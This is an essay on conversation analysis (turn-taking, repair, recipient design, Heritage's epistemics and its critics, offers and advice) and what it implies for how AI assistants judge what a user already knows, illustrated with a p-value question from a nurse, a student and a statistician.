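# What conversation analysis teaches about how AI assistants should model what a user already knows

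## The problem of explaining to someone whose knowledge you cannot see

Conversation analysis is the study of how people organise talk, using recordings and detailed transcripts. It developed within sociology in the 1960s and 70s. Much of it examines how speakers fit what they say to what the listener already knows. Designers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini face the same practical problem, because people constantly ask these systems to explain things and usually give very little sign of what they already know.

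Suppose a nurse reading a trial of a new wound dressing, a student in a first statistics course, and a statistician each type "What does a p-value of 0.03 mean?" into the same assistant. The standard answer is that a p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In the nurse's trial, the null hypothesis is that the dressing makes no difference. If that were true, a result at least this far from "no difference" would turn up about three times in a hundred.

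That answer suits the student best, but even the student needs more. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* and found misreadings in every group. A common one is to treat the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In one survey they cover, psychology students had to choose what a significant result means, and only 13.2% picked the right option, which was that none of the other four followed. A student could read the definition above and conclude that there is a 3% chance the dressing is useless.

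The nurse, by contrast, needs to decide whether to change the dressing. Nurses read research to make such decisions about patients, as *Use of Research in the Nursing Practice* describes, but a p-value cannot settle this one because it does not measure the size or importance of an effect. Yet in another survey from the review, about a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that statistical significance guarantees clinical significance. An answer that helps the nurse would focus on how many more wounds healed, with little about test statistics.

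For the statistician, the definition is a *redundant explanation*, an explanation of something the user already knows well. The statistician presumably asked for some other reason. Perhaps they want a sentence for lay readers, or are testing the assistant. They may also be interested in the old dispute between Ronald Fisher, who treated the p-value as a measure of evidence in the particular case, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who wanted a rule that would control errors over many repetitions.

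A user's job title is a poor guide to what they know. Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022), in *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, asked 75 doctoral students and 64 statisticians and epidemiologists whether a significant result (P = 0.024) proves anything about a hypothesis or gives its probability. It does neither, but only 10.7% of the doctoral students and 12.5% of the professionals got both points right. Some of the wrong answers may reflect loose wording, since a statistician who agrees that the null hypothesis now looks "improbable" might still define the p-value correctly if asked, and the 2026 review lists surveys in this field that had faulty questions. Still, an assistant shouldn't assume it can skip the definition because a user says they are a statistician. A person's level of understanding isn't fixed, either. In *Not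 a panacea* (2026), medical students each read three research abstracts, and the average number of false statements about p-values that they accepted, out of six, ranged from 1.76 to 2.85 depending on what they had just read.

*Information calibration* means matching the amount, depth and order of information to what the user knows and can take in. The three askers need the same fact calibrated differently, but they have sent identical short messages.

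### What an assistant has to go on

In a typed chat, evidence of what the user knows comes from four places. The first is the wording of the message, which is often informative: someone who writes "two-sided p = 0.03, unadjusted" probably knows some statistics. Earlier turns also help, since a person who has just asked what a control group is probably does not want a likelihood ratio. Some assistants have a stored memory of notes from previous conversations, though these may be out of date or about someone else who uses the same keyboard. Users also sometimes state their background, with the limits that the surveys show. In the p-value case, the wording is identical and there are no earlier turns, so the assistant can rely only on memory or a stated background, if it has either.

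A person explaining something in person can watch the listener's face. People who can see each other use gaze, gesture, head movements and facial expression, and these signals carry meaning of their own, as Kendrick and Holler (2024) point out in *Conversation*. People on the telephone can still hear tone and pauses, but typing removes all of these signals. A spoken assistant gets some of the sound back, though its developers have to make use of it.

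Philosophers of language call what is missing here *common ground*, the information that the parties presume they share. On the standard view, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground. If we agree that it is sunny, and you accept my remark that it is warm enough for the beach, we can both rely on those facts in whatever we say next. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, apply this view to language models. They also apply the idea of *context collapse*, in which a technology merges several distinct audiences into one and the speaker can no longer tailor the message to any of them. The textbook answer to the p-value question looks like a small case of this. They also suggest that the way language models work may fundamentally limit how well they handle context. This argument is based on the models' design,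 so it needs checking against how assistants perform in use.

Training material may also play a part. In the National Centre for Research Methods' recorded discussion *Conversation Design and Conversational AI Meets Conversation Analysis*, Cathy Pearl of Google remarked that developers often train large language models on written text and not on spoken dialogue. Textbook writers cannot see when a reader is confused. A system that learned from textbooks could plausibly explain things as textbooks do, although Pearl's remark does not establish that.

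### How conversation analysts work

In the same discussion, the conversation analyst Elizabeth Stokoe spoke of a gap between what people say about how conversation works and how it demonstrably works. Because of this gap, analysts record talk that would have happened anyway, at dinner tables or on the telephone, and transcribe it in far more detail than a court reporter would. A dash marks a word cut short, colons mark a stretched sound, and a number in brackets gives the length of a silence in seconds, to the nearest tenth. These details matter because participants react to them. For example, a silence of 0.8 seconds before "yes" can change what the "yes" means.

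Analysts usually then build a collection, gathering many fragments in which the same thing seems to happen and working out what they have in common. Kendrick, Brown and colleagues (2020) did this in *Sequence organization* across 12 languages, from Mandarin to Argentine Sign Language. For nearly every pattern, they required at least three clear examples per language, and the first author checked each candidate and threw out the doubtful ones. This method can show that a pattern exists, but not how often it occurs. Analysts also work the other way round. In *Analyzing Single Episodes of Interaction*, Schegloff uses findings from past collections to explain one stretch of talk, much as someone reading a single chat log would.

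Conversation analysts check their interpretation of a remark, for example that it was a complaint, mainly by looking at what the other person did next. This is the *next-turn rule*, which the literature calls the next-turn proof procedure. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, observed that when speakers reply, they unavoidably show how they understood the previous turn. They show this primarily to each other, so that misunderstandings can be corrected, but an analyst can observe it too. van Burgsteden (2023), in *Next-turn proof procedure*, gives an example in which one speaker says that it's a beautiful day, isn't it, and the other replies "Yeh it's just gorgeous". The "yeh" gives the confirmation that "isn't it" invited. By adding their own assessment, the second speaker also treats the remark as an invitation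 to share an opinion.

"Proof" is too strong a word for this, and van Burgsteden gives reasons. One is that people dodge questions. In one courtroom recording, a lawyer put it to a witness that she knew the defendant was interested in her, and after 1.3 seconds she answered that he had asked how she had been. She had understood the lawyer but was resisting the implication. Another is that a turn has a meaning even if no next turn follows. This is a particular problem in chat. When the nurse replies "OK, but is that a big difference?", the reply shows what the first answer left out. If the nurse closes the window instead, the assistant cannot tell whether the user was satisfied or baffled.

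### The terms, with examples

Imagine that the nurse, Ana, is talking over the dressing trial with Ben, a hospital statistician.

A *turn* is one speaker's stretch of talk, up to a point where someone else may take over. When Ana says "I've finished the paper" and Ben replies "Already?", he comes in at a point where he could anticipate that her sentence might be complete. Sacks and colleagues argued that speakers do not set the length of their turns alone, since a listener can start speaking at any such point or let the speaker continue. In typed chat, the user has no control over how long the assistant's answer runs, apart from pressing a stop button.

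Turns often come as a *paired action*, in which the first turn makes a particular kind of response due. "Is 0.03 significant?" asks Ana, and Ben answers, "By the usual cut-off, yes." This link is a norm, and people act on it when the response doesn't come. In a Mandarin recording from Kendrick and colleagues, a boy asks his mother to save him the last of the milk. She says nothing. He asks her at least not to give it to his sister. When she still says nothing, he adds a phrase meaning roughly "all right or not?" and she answers.

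A *sequence* is a run of turns built around such a pair, and speakers can expand it in three places. Before the pair, Ana may say "Can I ask you a stats thing?" and Ben may reply "Go on." Within the pair, after Ana asks what the 0.03 means, Ben may ask "For healing or for pain?" and she may reply "Healing." After he answers her original question, Ana may add "So it's not the odds that they're wrong?" and Ben may reply "No, it isn't." Schegloff notes in *Sequence Organization in Interaction* (2007) that the person who owes the answer can start the middle expansion, as an assistant does when it asks a clarifying question.

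*Repair* covers the practices by which people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. "They rejected the null," says Ben. "The what?" says Ana. Nobody has made a mistake here. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses "repair" rather than "correction" because the same practices deal with trouble that involves no mistake, such as a forgotten name or a word lost in noise. Either party can begin a repair. Ana's "The what?" takes little effort and shows Ben which word gave the trouble.

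*Recipient design* means fitting what one says, and how one says it, to the person addressed. When Ana asks "What did they find?", Ben says "More wounds healed, though it might be luck." He might have told a fellow statistician "Point estimate's fine, interval's wide." Sacks and colleagues found recipient design in people's choice of words and topics, and in the order in which they take things up. Deppermann says in *When recipient design fails* that it depends on what the speaker knows of the recipient and has been through with them. He studied driving lessons, where instructors sometimes got it wrong. A related habit is *minimization*, saying the least that will do and adding more only if that fails. If Ana asks "Who ran it?", Ben can say "Okafor", then add "from the burns unit" if she looks blank.

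*Epistemic status* is how much each party counts as knowing about a matter, relative to the other. Heritage (2026), in *Epistemic Status*, writes K+ for the more knowing party and K− for the less knowing. Status varies by topic, and Ben is K+ on tests but K− on wounds. Status can also determine what an utterance does. If Ana says "You've read the whole trial", Ben will treat it as a question and answer "Twice", because he knows what he has read and she doesn't. Likewise, a nurse who types "So there's a 3% chance it's a fluke" is probably asking the assistant to confirm it (and the answer is no), while a statistician who types the same thing might be testing whether the assistant catches the error.

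*Epistemic stance* is how much a speaker presents themselves as knowing in a given turn. When Ana asks "What's a null hypothesis?", she takes an unknowing stance, and Ben answers "The assumption of no effect." But Ben could ask a trainee the same question as a test. In *Epistemic Stance*, Heritage (2026) gives the example of "What's the time?", which was a real question if the asker responds to the answer with "Oh thank you" and an exam question if they respond with "That's right". The two exchanges differ only in this third turn, after the answer has been given. People normally take some care to keep their stance in line with their epistemic status. Heritage describes a caller reporting a road accident who first says that the people aren't injured, then that they don't look injured, and then that they say they're fine. *The Epistemic Engine* (Heritage, 2012) treats the imbalance of information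 between speakers as one of the forces that start sequences and let them die away.

*Preference organization* is the pattern by which some responses come promptly and plainly and others with delay and excuse. "Shall I take you through the methods?" asks Ben. "Well, that's kind, but I'm on in five minutes," says Ana. If she had said yes, she would not have needed the delay or the excuse. "Preference" here describes the form of a response, not what the speaker wants. Ana may long to hear about the methods and still refuse in this form, and a person who dreads the lecture can say "Yes, please" without a pause. Schegloff and colleagues said in a footnote that they meant features of turns and sequences, not the participants' motives. According to Pillet-Shore (2023), in *Preference*, most scholars in the field agree, though a minority wants to keep a link with personal wishes. The term may also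 confuse readers who come from AI, where it usually means which of two answers a rater picked.

### Three questions for the evidence

A nurse, a student and a statistician need explanations of different depth, but an assistant may be unable to tell which of them is asking before it answers. It could aim for a middle level, guess from limited cues, ask the user first, or give a minimal answer and let the user request more.

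Users also rarely stop at one question. They often ask a *question series*, which is several questions on one subject in an order the user chooses. The nurse might ask about the p-value, then the size of the effect, then whether the patients resembled those on the ward, which is not the order a textbook would use. Should the assistant answer each question as it comes, or supply what the user has not asked for yet?

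An assistant also chooses between imposing detail and offering it. It can add three paragraphs on confidence intervals, or it can end its answer with a *closing offer*, a question that proposes further help or detail ("Would you like to see how big the effect was?"). The offer lets the user decide, but it may become a habit. A user who doesn't know what a confidence interval is can also hardly judge whether to accept an offer to explain it.

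Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Recordings of conversations show what people do when being understood has real consequences, but the analyst cannot change one factor and hold the rest constant. Experimenters can, though usually only by setting an artificial task. Working systems show whether designers can get a machine to track a user's knowledge, and transcripts of people using language models are the most directly relevant evidence. Tests with simulated users, programs that play the user's part, are easy to repeat but only as good as the imitation. Satisfaction ratings record what people liked, which may differ from what they could do afterwards, as measured by learning scores.

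## Recordings of everyday talk: how speakers find out and use what a listener knows

Friends talking at dinner or on the telephone constantly have to judge what the others have already heard, and they usually do so without asking directly. Conversation analysts have used recordings to work out how they do this, and designers can compare an assistant's behavior with these findings.

### Not telling people what they already know

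Harvey Sacks, who founded conversation analysis, proposed a general rule that speakers should not tell people what they assume those people already know. Goodwin noted in *The Interactive Construction of a Sentence in Natural Conversation* (1979) that the rule applies to announcements, stories and reports. It depends on the speaker's estimate of what the listener knows, which may be wrong. The listener can confirm, deny or negotiate that estimate.

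Speakers base much of their estimate of what a listener knows on relationships. In a 1971 lecture, Sacks observed that married people are supposed to tell each other almost any news at the first opportunity. He imagined a husband who gets a raise on Wednesday and first mentions it on Saturday night, in front of friends. His wife might well suspect that he had a reason for waiting. Because people expect couples to share news promptly, dinner guests can assume that a wife already knows her husband's news, even if nobody has said so. Couples in company therefore often have to break the rule against telling people what they already know, because one of them is telling the guests something the other has heard before. Sacks concluded that speakers relax the rule for spouses.

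An assistant has no such relationship with the user, but it does have a record of what it has told them, at least within the same conversation. If it explains p-values in one answer and defines them again three answers later, it breaks Sacks's rule when it could have followed it without guessing what the user knew.

### Trying out a name

People also choose names to suit the listener. A speaker might refer to a neighbour as "Mary", "Mrs. Smith", "John's Mom", "Fido's owner" or "the woman who drives the white BMW". Many of these may be correct, as Heritage points out in *Epistemics* (2026), and the choice depends mostly on what the speaker thinks the listener knows about Mary.

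Sacks and Schegloff's 1979 paper on referring to people describes two preferences that affect how speakers refer to someone. Minimization here means using a single short form, and recipient design means using a form that this particular listener will recognise. "Mary" satisfies both if the listener knows her. When the speaker isn't sure whether the listener does, the preferences conflict, because the short form may fail and a longer one may be unnecessary.

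Speakers try the short form first, saying "Mary?" with rising intonation and pausing briefly. If the listener nods, they continue the story. If not, they add a little ("Mary Smith?"), pause again, and then perhaps try "Fido's owner?" (The names are Heritage's, ordered here to illustrate the practice.) They stop as soon as the listener recognises her. Recognition therefore takes priority over brevity, but speakers lengthen the description only one step at a time.

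Using the same method for explanations, by giving the technical term and adding a gloss only if the user needs it, has two problems. A nod takes a fraction of a second, whereas a user in a typed chat has to read each attempt and write a reply. The more serious problem is that a user can recognise a term without understanding it. A listener can usually either place Mary or not, but a student can recognise "p-value" at once and still misread it, and a check like "you know p-values?" would not reveal this.

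### One sentence for three listeners

Goodwin's paper is about a single sentence, videotaped at a dinner in West Philadelphia in January 1973. John and his wife Beth had invited another couple, Don and Ann. Tidied up, John's sentence was "I gave up smoking cigarettes one week ago today actually." Don says "yeah" after "cigarettes", and 0.4 seconds later John goes on. John looks at Don during "I gave up smoking cigarettes", at Beth during "one week ago today", and at Ann during "actually".

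The first part is news for Don, who has not seen John for some time. Beth has been living with John all week and knows that he has stopped smoking, so John risks breaking Sacks's rule when he turns to her. He solves this by turning the news into an anniversary, since she may not have noticed that he stopped exactly a week ago. The new ending also tells Don something, because he didn't know when John had stopped.

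Goodwin had evidence that John changed course in the middle. After the pause, John said "l-uh: one-one week ago t'da:y". The abandoned "l-" could be the start of "last week" or "last Monday", which would have suited a listener who had not heard the news, but not Beth, who had. John also stressed the second "one" as though he had just discovered something.

Beth kept eating and did not look up after the change. Ann, who had been staring into the middle distance, raised her head and looked at Beth. John then turned to Ann and added "actually". The extra word gave Ann time to look at him. It also changed the sentence again, from marking an anniversary for someone who knew about it to reporting it to someone who didn't. Ann answered, "Really? And you quit for good?"

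This is good evidence that a speaker can adjust to a listener's knowledge within a second or two, because the recording shows John dropping a word, restarting and moving his eyes. It is less certain that the dropped word was "last", which is inferred from one consonant. Goodwin said the anniversary was not a typical solution. When speakers turn to someone who already knows the story, they more often act unsure about a detail and ask that person to confirm it, as John could have done with "last Monday?"

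An assistant talking to our statistician could use either solution. It could attach the familiar definition to something the statistician may not know, such as how the researchers corrected for multiple tests, or ask the statistician to confirm a detail ("this is the unadjusted value, I take it?"). However, John could see who he was talking to and revised his sentence as he spoke, while an assistant typically gets its first reaction only after it has finished.

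### Checking before telling

Speakers can also find out whether something is news before they tell it. In a case from Pillet-Shore's *Announcing* (2023), a woman called Jen comes home to the apartment she shares with Bella and says "guess what". Bella quietly and immediately says "what". Jen bounces up and down, smiling, then announces in the sing-song of a children's taunt that she has a job interview. Bella treats this as news and shares her excitement.

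"Guess what" is a *pre-announcement*, a term from work that Alene Terasaki first presented in 1976. Like Ana's "Can I ask you a stats thing?", it is an expansion before the main pair of turns. The speaker uses it to signal that news is coming. The listener can then give a go-ahead, as Bella did, or say that they have already heard, which saves the speaker from repeating it. Terasaki noted that speakers do not need to be certain that their listener hasn't heard. This makes the practice useful to a speaker who is unsure.

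Speakers don't always check whether the listener already knows. In another of Pillet-Shore's recordings, Chase tells his brother Mark that their cousin Darin is engaged, without first asking whether Mark has heard. He raises his eyebrows, slows down, pronounces each sound fully and starts to smile, so that Mark can tell this is news. If Mark had already known, Chase would have found out only after telling him.

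A closing offer such as "Would you like me to explain confidence intervals?" is a way to find out whether the user wants the explanation, while a pre-announcement such as "Have you come across confidence intervals?" is a way to find out only whether it would be new. Even someone who has never met the term can answer the second question. A "yes" is a less reliable guide to what the user knows than a "no", because people can recognize a term without understanding it.

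### "Oh"

When someone is told something, their first word in reply often shows whether it was news to them. In a telephone call that Heritage uses as an example, Ida tells Jenny that "the things" have arrived from Barker and Stonehouse. Before Ida has quite finished, Jenny begins a long "Oh", and then asks if she can come round. In 1984, Heritage described "oh" as a sign that the speaker's state of knowledge has just changed. By saying it, Jenny treats what Ida told her as something she did not know.

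Goodwin observed that Don's "yeah" at the dinner neither treated John's announcement as news nor asked for more. He suggested that this response may have given John a reason to begin a phrase like "last week", which would have stressed that the event had happened since the two men last met.

"Oh" can also follow information that nobody asked for directly. Emma telephones Nancy and remarks that Nancy's line has been busy. She is reporting only what she could observe from her end, and Nancy must know the rest. Nancy explains that her father's wife had called, and that she always talks for a long time when his wife calls, because his wife can afford it and Nancy can't. Emma says "Oh". Heritage takes the example from Anita Pomerantz, who called this way of getting information "fishing". Users of an assistant do something similar when they type only "the confidence interval includes zero", describing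 what they can see and leaving the assistant to explain it.

But people can say "oh", and so claim to have learned something, without having understood. Jenny only had to understand that some goods had arrived. The nurse could say "oh" to a definition of the p-value and still misunderstand it in the usual way.

### Heritage's theory of who knows what

Heritage built a general theory around findings like these. It draws on the linguist William Labov and his co-author David Fanshel, who in 1977 distinguished events that only speaker A knows about, that only speaker B knows about, that both know about, that everyone present knows about, and that people dispute. Some languages mark some of these distinctions in their grammar. Japanese speakers can end a turn with *yo* if they alone know the matter, and with *ne* if the other person knows it too.

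People's epistemic stance usually fits their epistemic status (K+ for the more knowing party, K− for the less). Heritage grants in *Action formation and its epistemic (and other) backgrounds* (2013) that when the two fit, wording is a fairly reliable guide to what someone is doing. The theory's most distinctive claim, which Heritage argued for in *Epistemics in action* (2012), is that when stance and status conflict, status decides whether a turn asks for information or gives it.

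One of Heritage's examples comes from a medical consultation. The doctor asks, "Are you married?" and the patient says no. "You're divorced currently," says the doctor, and the patient says "Mm hm." The doctor's second remark is grammatically a statement, but the patient confirms it as if it were a question. On Heritage's account, she does so because she is the authority on her own marital status. Conversely, a speaker who asks a question but already knows the answer may be asking it rhetorically, without expecting a reply.

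Lynch's *The inference making machine meets the epistemic engine* quotes the theory's central statement that a speaker who indicates an imbalance of information has done enough to start a sequence and justify it. The sequence closes when the parties acknowledge that the imbalance has gone "for all practical purposes". In the call about the delivery, Ida opens by saying that she has rung to tell Jenny something. Jenny's "Oh" acknowledges that she now knows, and they can move on to whether she may come round.

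If Heritage is right, an explanation is complete when both people share enough knowledge for their present purpose, however much of the subject is left. The nurse might reach that point after two sentences about wound healing, while a student preparing for an exam would need much more. A textbook writer has to choose one stopping point for both.

Heritage went further and claimed that people must keep track of who knows what at all times in order to understand each other. He compared this to a "ticker" running throughout the conversation. This part of the theory provoked the strongest objections.

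### Who decides what a speaker knows?

In 2016 the journal *Discourse Studies* published a special issue criticizing Heritage's theory, titled "The epistemics of Epistemics". The critics' central objection was that Heritage decided for himself who was K+ and who was K−, often from general assumptions about people, and then used that decision to explain the talk. Conversation analysts are supposed to base their interpretations on what the participants show each other, as in the next-turn rule.

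Lindwall, Lymer and Ivarsson (2016), in *Epistemic status and the recognizability of social actions*, went back to Heritage's own examples to argue that what each speaker was doing was already clear from the earlier turns. Ida had said that she was ringing to tell Jenny something, so Jenny could hardly mistake what followed for a question. The doctor was working through a list of questions about the patient's history, and "You're divorced currently" was the next one.

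Lindwall and colleagues had a similar answer to an example about a chicken. Jan and Ivy are on the phone about a meal, and Jan says "It's *been* cooked." Heritage thought this could only be a request for confirmation because the chicken was Ivy's and in her kitchen. Lindwall and colleagues pointed out that the two women had just spoken at the same time. Ivy had said twice that the chicken had been cooked, and Jan was repeating it to check that she had heard correctly. This is an ordinary repair, and it would work the same way no matter whose chicken or kitchen it was.

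The most damaging example is an argument between two friends. Debbie accuses Shelley of abandoning her girlfriends for men, and Shelley asks, "So when other time have I ever done that?" Heritage treated this as a rhetorical question, because Shelley is the authority on her own behaviour. But Lindwall and colleagues looked at more of the recording and found that when Debbie gave no clear instance, Shelley supplied some herself. She admitted she had missed Debbie's party because of a man called Jay, and later conceded she probably should have gone to a Halloween party. The two were arguing about whether Shelley knew best how she had treated her friends.

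Lynch tried to apply the K+ and K− labels line by line to a call that Sacks had discussed in a lecture in 1964. A man rings a suicide prevention centre after a quarrel with his wife. He says he went to move her out of the way, and that her sister had called the police. The counsellor asks, "Didn't you smack her one?" The man says no. The counsellor replies, "You're not telling me the story, Mr. B.," and the man soon admits he shoved her. He was there and the counsellor was not, so he ought to be K+ throughout. Yet the counsellor corrects his story, relying only on the story itself and the common assumption that people don't call the police for nothing. Lynch could assign status without trouble only to the opening question, "then what happened?"

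Lindwall and Lynch's *Are you asking me or are you telling me?* directly checks Heritage's claim about confusion over who knows what. During a television interview about a vote in Congress, the CNN reporter Wolf Blitzer remarked to the political consultant Kevin Madden, "You realize of course the Democrats are going to win." Madden replied, "Are you asking me or are you telling me?" Heritage interpreted the reply as brief but genuine confusion. Lindwall and Lynch collected 50 uses of the phrase from recordings, films, television and books. Only a few could be read as confusion, and the rest accompanied challenges, objections and disagreements. The collection is too mixed to show reliably how often the phrase signals confusion, but it weakens Heritage's reading of Madden. They concluded that knowledge matters to people on some occasions but not all.

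### The replies

Heritage (2018), in *The ubiquity of epistemics*, rejected the criticisms outright, denying that he had replaced the study of social norms with a psychology of hidden causes, that he had flouted the next-turn rule, or that he thought conversation was driven mainly by a need to trade information. His collaborator Geoffrey Raymond also replied and, in a passage that Lynch quotes, restated the principle that status "trumps" grammar when the two conflict. Heritage's defenders said that the critics had confused the participants' attention to what they know, which is visible in their talk, with the analyst's description of it. They also defended the use of large collections, because a pattern that recurs across many conversations does not depend on the reading of any one of them.

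The strongest evidence for Heritage's view comes from speakers who correct themselves. In one telephone call, Lesley tells Hal that she rang him, she thinks last night. She begins, "But you were-", then breaks off and asks, "were you out?" Heritage explains that she had started to assert something that Hal knew and she didn't. Lesley changed the statement into a question herself, so no analyst had to assign her a K−. John's abandoned "l-" is similar evidence.

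The alternative that Lindwall and colleagues propose also relies on assumptions about who knows what. They say that the patient recognised "You're divorced currently" as a question because it came in the course of a medical history. But in a medical history the doctor collects facts that the patient has and the doctor lacks, so someone who understands the activity already understands who is supposed to know what. They also discuss an invented example in which "It's raining" is probably a question when it comes from someone who has just woken up indoors and is phoning a friend in the park. They attribute this to context and see no need to mention knowledge, but being indoors seems to matter only because the speaker can't see the weather.

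Heritage's examples do not establish that people track knowledge in every turn, so the critics have the stronger argument on that point. But the critics have not shown that people can do without tracking knowledge. As of 2026 neither side has conceded, and Heritage writes that he and others have effectively rebutted the critics.

### A stored estimate of what the user knows

An assistant that kept a record of its user's knowledge, such as "statistics: expert", would be doing what the critics accused Heritage of doing. It would assign the user a status from outside the conversation and then use that status to interpret what they say. Shelley's case shows how this can go wrong even when the assumption is plausible.

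A better record would be narrower and would include its evidence. "Used 'unadjusted' correctly on Tuesday" is more useful than "expert" because the assistant can tell what the evidence covers. It can leave out a definition of "unadjusted", but it can't assume from this entry that the user understands confidence intervals. The assistant should also give more weight to the current conversation than to the record. Suppose a user marked as an expert reads an explanation of the p-value and writes "So there's a 3% chance it's a fluke." The user is most likely trying to restate the explanation they just read, and the assistant should correct the mistake. If the assistant relied on the record, it might decide that the user was testing it or speaking loosely.

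Both sides of the dispute help explain why it is a problem for an assistant to hide its estimate of what a user knows. Heritage holds that epistemic status works only because the parties recognise it in common, and his critics insist that whatever matters to the participants must show in their talk. When Chase tells Mark about Darin's engagement, Mark can see that Chase thinks he hasn't heard, and can correct him if he has. A user can't correct a hidden estimate in the same way. An assistant could state its estimate briefly, such as "I'll assume you know what a null hypothesis is", and the user could then object. This is much shorter than a redundant explanation, but it would not be worth doing in every answer, and if Lindwall and Lynch are right, many exchanges don't depend on anyone's knowledge at all.

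### What recordings of everyday talk leave open

Developers have built software that copies some of these practices, but they cannot learn from the recordings how well a practice works. No one can rerun the dinner with John saying "last Monday" to Beth and see whether she looks up, and no one tested Jenny or Ann afterwards on what they had understood. An analyst can establish that Jenny treated something as news, but a developer judging an explanation would also want to know whether the listener could use it the next day.

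The recordings also give little idea of how common each practice is. Goodwin had more than fifty hours of tape and wrote mainly about one sentence, which he chose because it was revealing. To learn how often people check what a listener knows before they explain, a designer would need a count of the times they check and the times they could have but didn't.

The people in these recordings are mostly friends and relatives, and much of what they tell each other is personal news, such as a job interview, an engagement or a week without cigarettes. They often know roughly when they last spoke and what has happened since. A user and an assistant may have no shared past, and they are more likely to be discussing a concept than an event. Studies of professionals giving advice are closer to that situation, because explaining is part of a professional's job.

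Finally, people follow Sacks's rule partly for social reasons. A wife who hears about the raise on Saturday has a grievance against her husband, and an expert may be insulted when a colleague explains the basics. People may not take offence in the same way when a machine does it. They might skip the paragraph, and then a redundant explanation would waste some reading time but do little other harm. Recordings of people talking to one another can't show whether people react this way to machines.

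## Recordings of professional advice and diagnosis: explanation offered and explanation imposed

People who explain things for a living, like friends at dinner, risk telling others what they already know. But they often have a duty to speak. A nurse visiting a new baby must warn the mother about a danger even if she hasn't asked. The nurse can wait for a question, offer to explain, or explain without asking, and recordings show how people respond.

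### How people accept and refuse

*Preference Organization* (Pillet-Shore, 2017) illustrates its subject with Ann's replies to two invitations from Bella. When Bella asks why Ann doesn't come and see her sometimes, Ann says "I would like to" before Bella has finished. When Bella suggests a visit that same morning, Ann breathes in, laughs a little, says "Well" and calls the idea sweet. She then says that she doesn't think she can make it, because she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay near the phone. Like Ann, people who refuse usually say that they can't, not that they don't want to. Her delay lets Bella hear a refusal coming and suggest another day before Ann has to say no.

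In 1984 Pomerantz described the same pattern in responses to opinions. Agreement tends to come at once, while disagreement tends to follow a silence, a "well" or a partial agreement. Self-criticism reverses this. If a friend says "I'm so stupid", people disagree promptly, and a silence sounds like agreement. The preferred response therefore depends on what the first speaker is doing. Accepting an offer is normally easy, but a guest may hesitate over the last piece of pie if the host hasn't had any. People can also give an answer in the way usual for its opposite, so that a quick, bare "no" sounds rude and a slow "yes" sounds reluctant.

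Yes/no questions usually lean towards one answer. "You've had your lunch?" leans towards yes, so someone who hasn't eaten has to go against the question to say so. Small changes in wording can alter this, and researchers have compared "some" with "any" in a trial of doctors' questions. In a recorded palliative care consultation, a clinician asks, "Is there anything else you guys wanted to mention or?" The trailing "or" makes it easier to say no.

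When an assistant ends an explanation with "Does that make sense?", the wording favours "yes", so a student who is lost has to go against it and admit to being confused. In a typed chat, a reluctant "yes" looks like any other. The software could time the reply, but a long gap may only mean that the student stepped away.

### Do people prefer offers to requests?

Donny telephones Marcia and tells her that his car has stalled. When she says nothing, he adds that he is up in the Glen, and she says "Oh." He says he doesn't know if this is possible and starts to explain what he has to do that morning, but he never asks for help. Schegloff used calls like this one to argue, in his 2007 book, that people prefer offers to requests. He said requests tend to come late in conversations, come with excuses, and are sometimes disguised as other actions. If he was right, an assistant should volunteer more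 detail so that users don't have to ask.

*The putative preference for offers over requests* (Kendrick and Drew, 2014) tested the claim about timing by plotting where 58 offers and 39 requests fell in British and American telephone calls. Most requests came near the beginning, often because the caller had rung to ask for something, and a smaller group came near the end. Offers mostly came late. In these calls, offering could also be as awkward as asking, because an offer of help implies that the other person needs it. Mary's husband had just lost his job when Leslie rang to offer an address that might help him find work. Leslie said she hoped Mary didn't mind her getting in touch, and explained herself at length before making the offer.

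The count shows that Schegloff's claim about timing is wrong, at least for these calls. It can't show whether people find requests harder to make, because it leaves out any requests they were too embarrassed to make. Pillet-Shore's review, published three years later, still lists a preference for offers.

Kendrick and Drew also describe a case that matters more for assistants. Molly, a student sitting on a campus bench, says that she hasn't eaten all day. Her friend Hanna says, "Well I've got a couple of oatcakes," and looks at her bag. Molly turns them down, but she could not have asked for them, because she didn't know they were there. Similarly, a mother at a family meal tells everyone that there is parmesan, in case anyone wants it on their soup.

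A good reason for an assistant to make offers is that they can tell users about something they don't know exists. A nurse who has never heard of confidence intervals can't ask about them. Sparing users a request is a weaker reason, since they may not be embarrassed to ask software for more. Hanna and the mother name what they have and let the others decide. An assistant could do the same by writing "the paper should also give a range of plausible values for the effect" before it offers to explain that range.

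In her remark, Molly reported a problem without asking for anything, which gave Hanna the chance to help but no obligation to do so. In *Recruitment*, Kendrick and Drew (2016) later arranged the ways of getting help along a continuum, from explicit requests, through practices that draw out an offer, to help that someone gives because they see the need coming. Professional advice often belongs at that last end, and the recipient may not agree that there was a need.

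### Health visitors and first-time mothers

Health visitors are British community nurses who visit families with young children. According to *Part 2* of the official guidance for England, updated in March 2026, the service is universal and starts before birth. The home visits support families and help health visitors spot risks to the child early. Mothers are therefore talking to someone who is both helping and checking on them.

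Heritage and Sefi (1992), in *Dilemmas of advice*, studied recordings of health visitors' visits to first-time mothers. In one, the health visitor watches the baby sucking on something and remarks that he's enjoying it. The father agrees, but the mother says that he isn't hungry, because he has just had his bottle. Nobody had suggested that he was hungry, but she answered as if the remark might be a criticism of how she was feeding him.

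Heritage and Sefi counted as advice any turn in which the health visitor "describes, recommends or otherwise forwards a preferred course of future action". Mothers started only seven of the advice sequences, or 10% of the total according to *“Doing being a good parent” in the pediatric clinic* (Ranzani, 2024). The health visitors started all the others, often with no sign that the mother wanted advice.

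When mothers did ask, they mostly proposed a course of action and asked the visitor to confirm it. An invented example is "I can give him cooled boiled water, can't I?" in place of "What can I give him to drink?" The visitor need only say yes, and the question shows that the mother already has a good idea of what to do. Other mothers reported that something was wrong and left the visitor to decide whether it called for advice. Heritage and Sefi thought mothers were afraid of seeming ignorant to someone with official authority to judge them.

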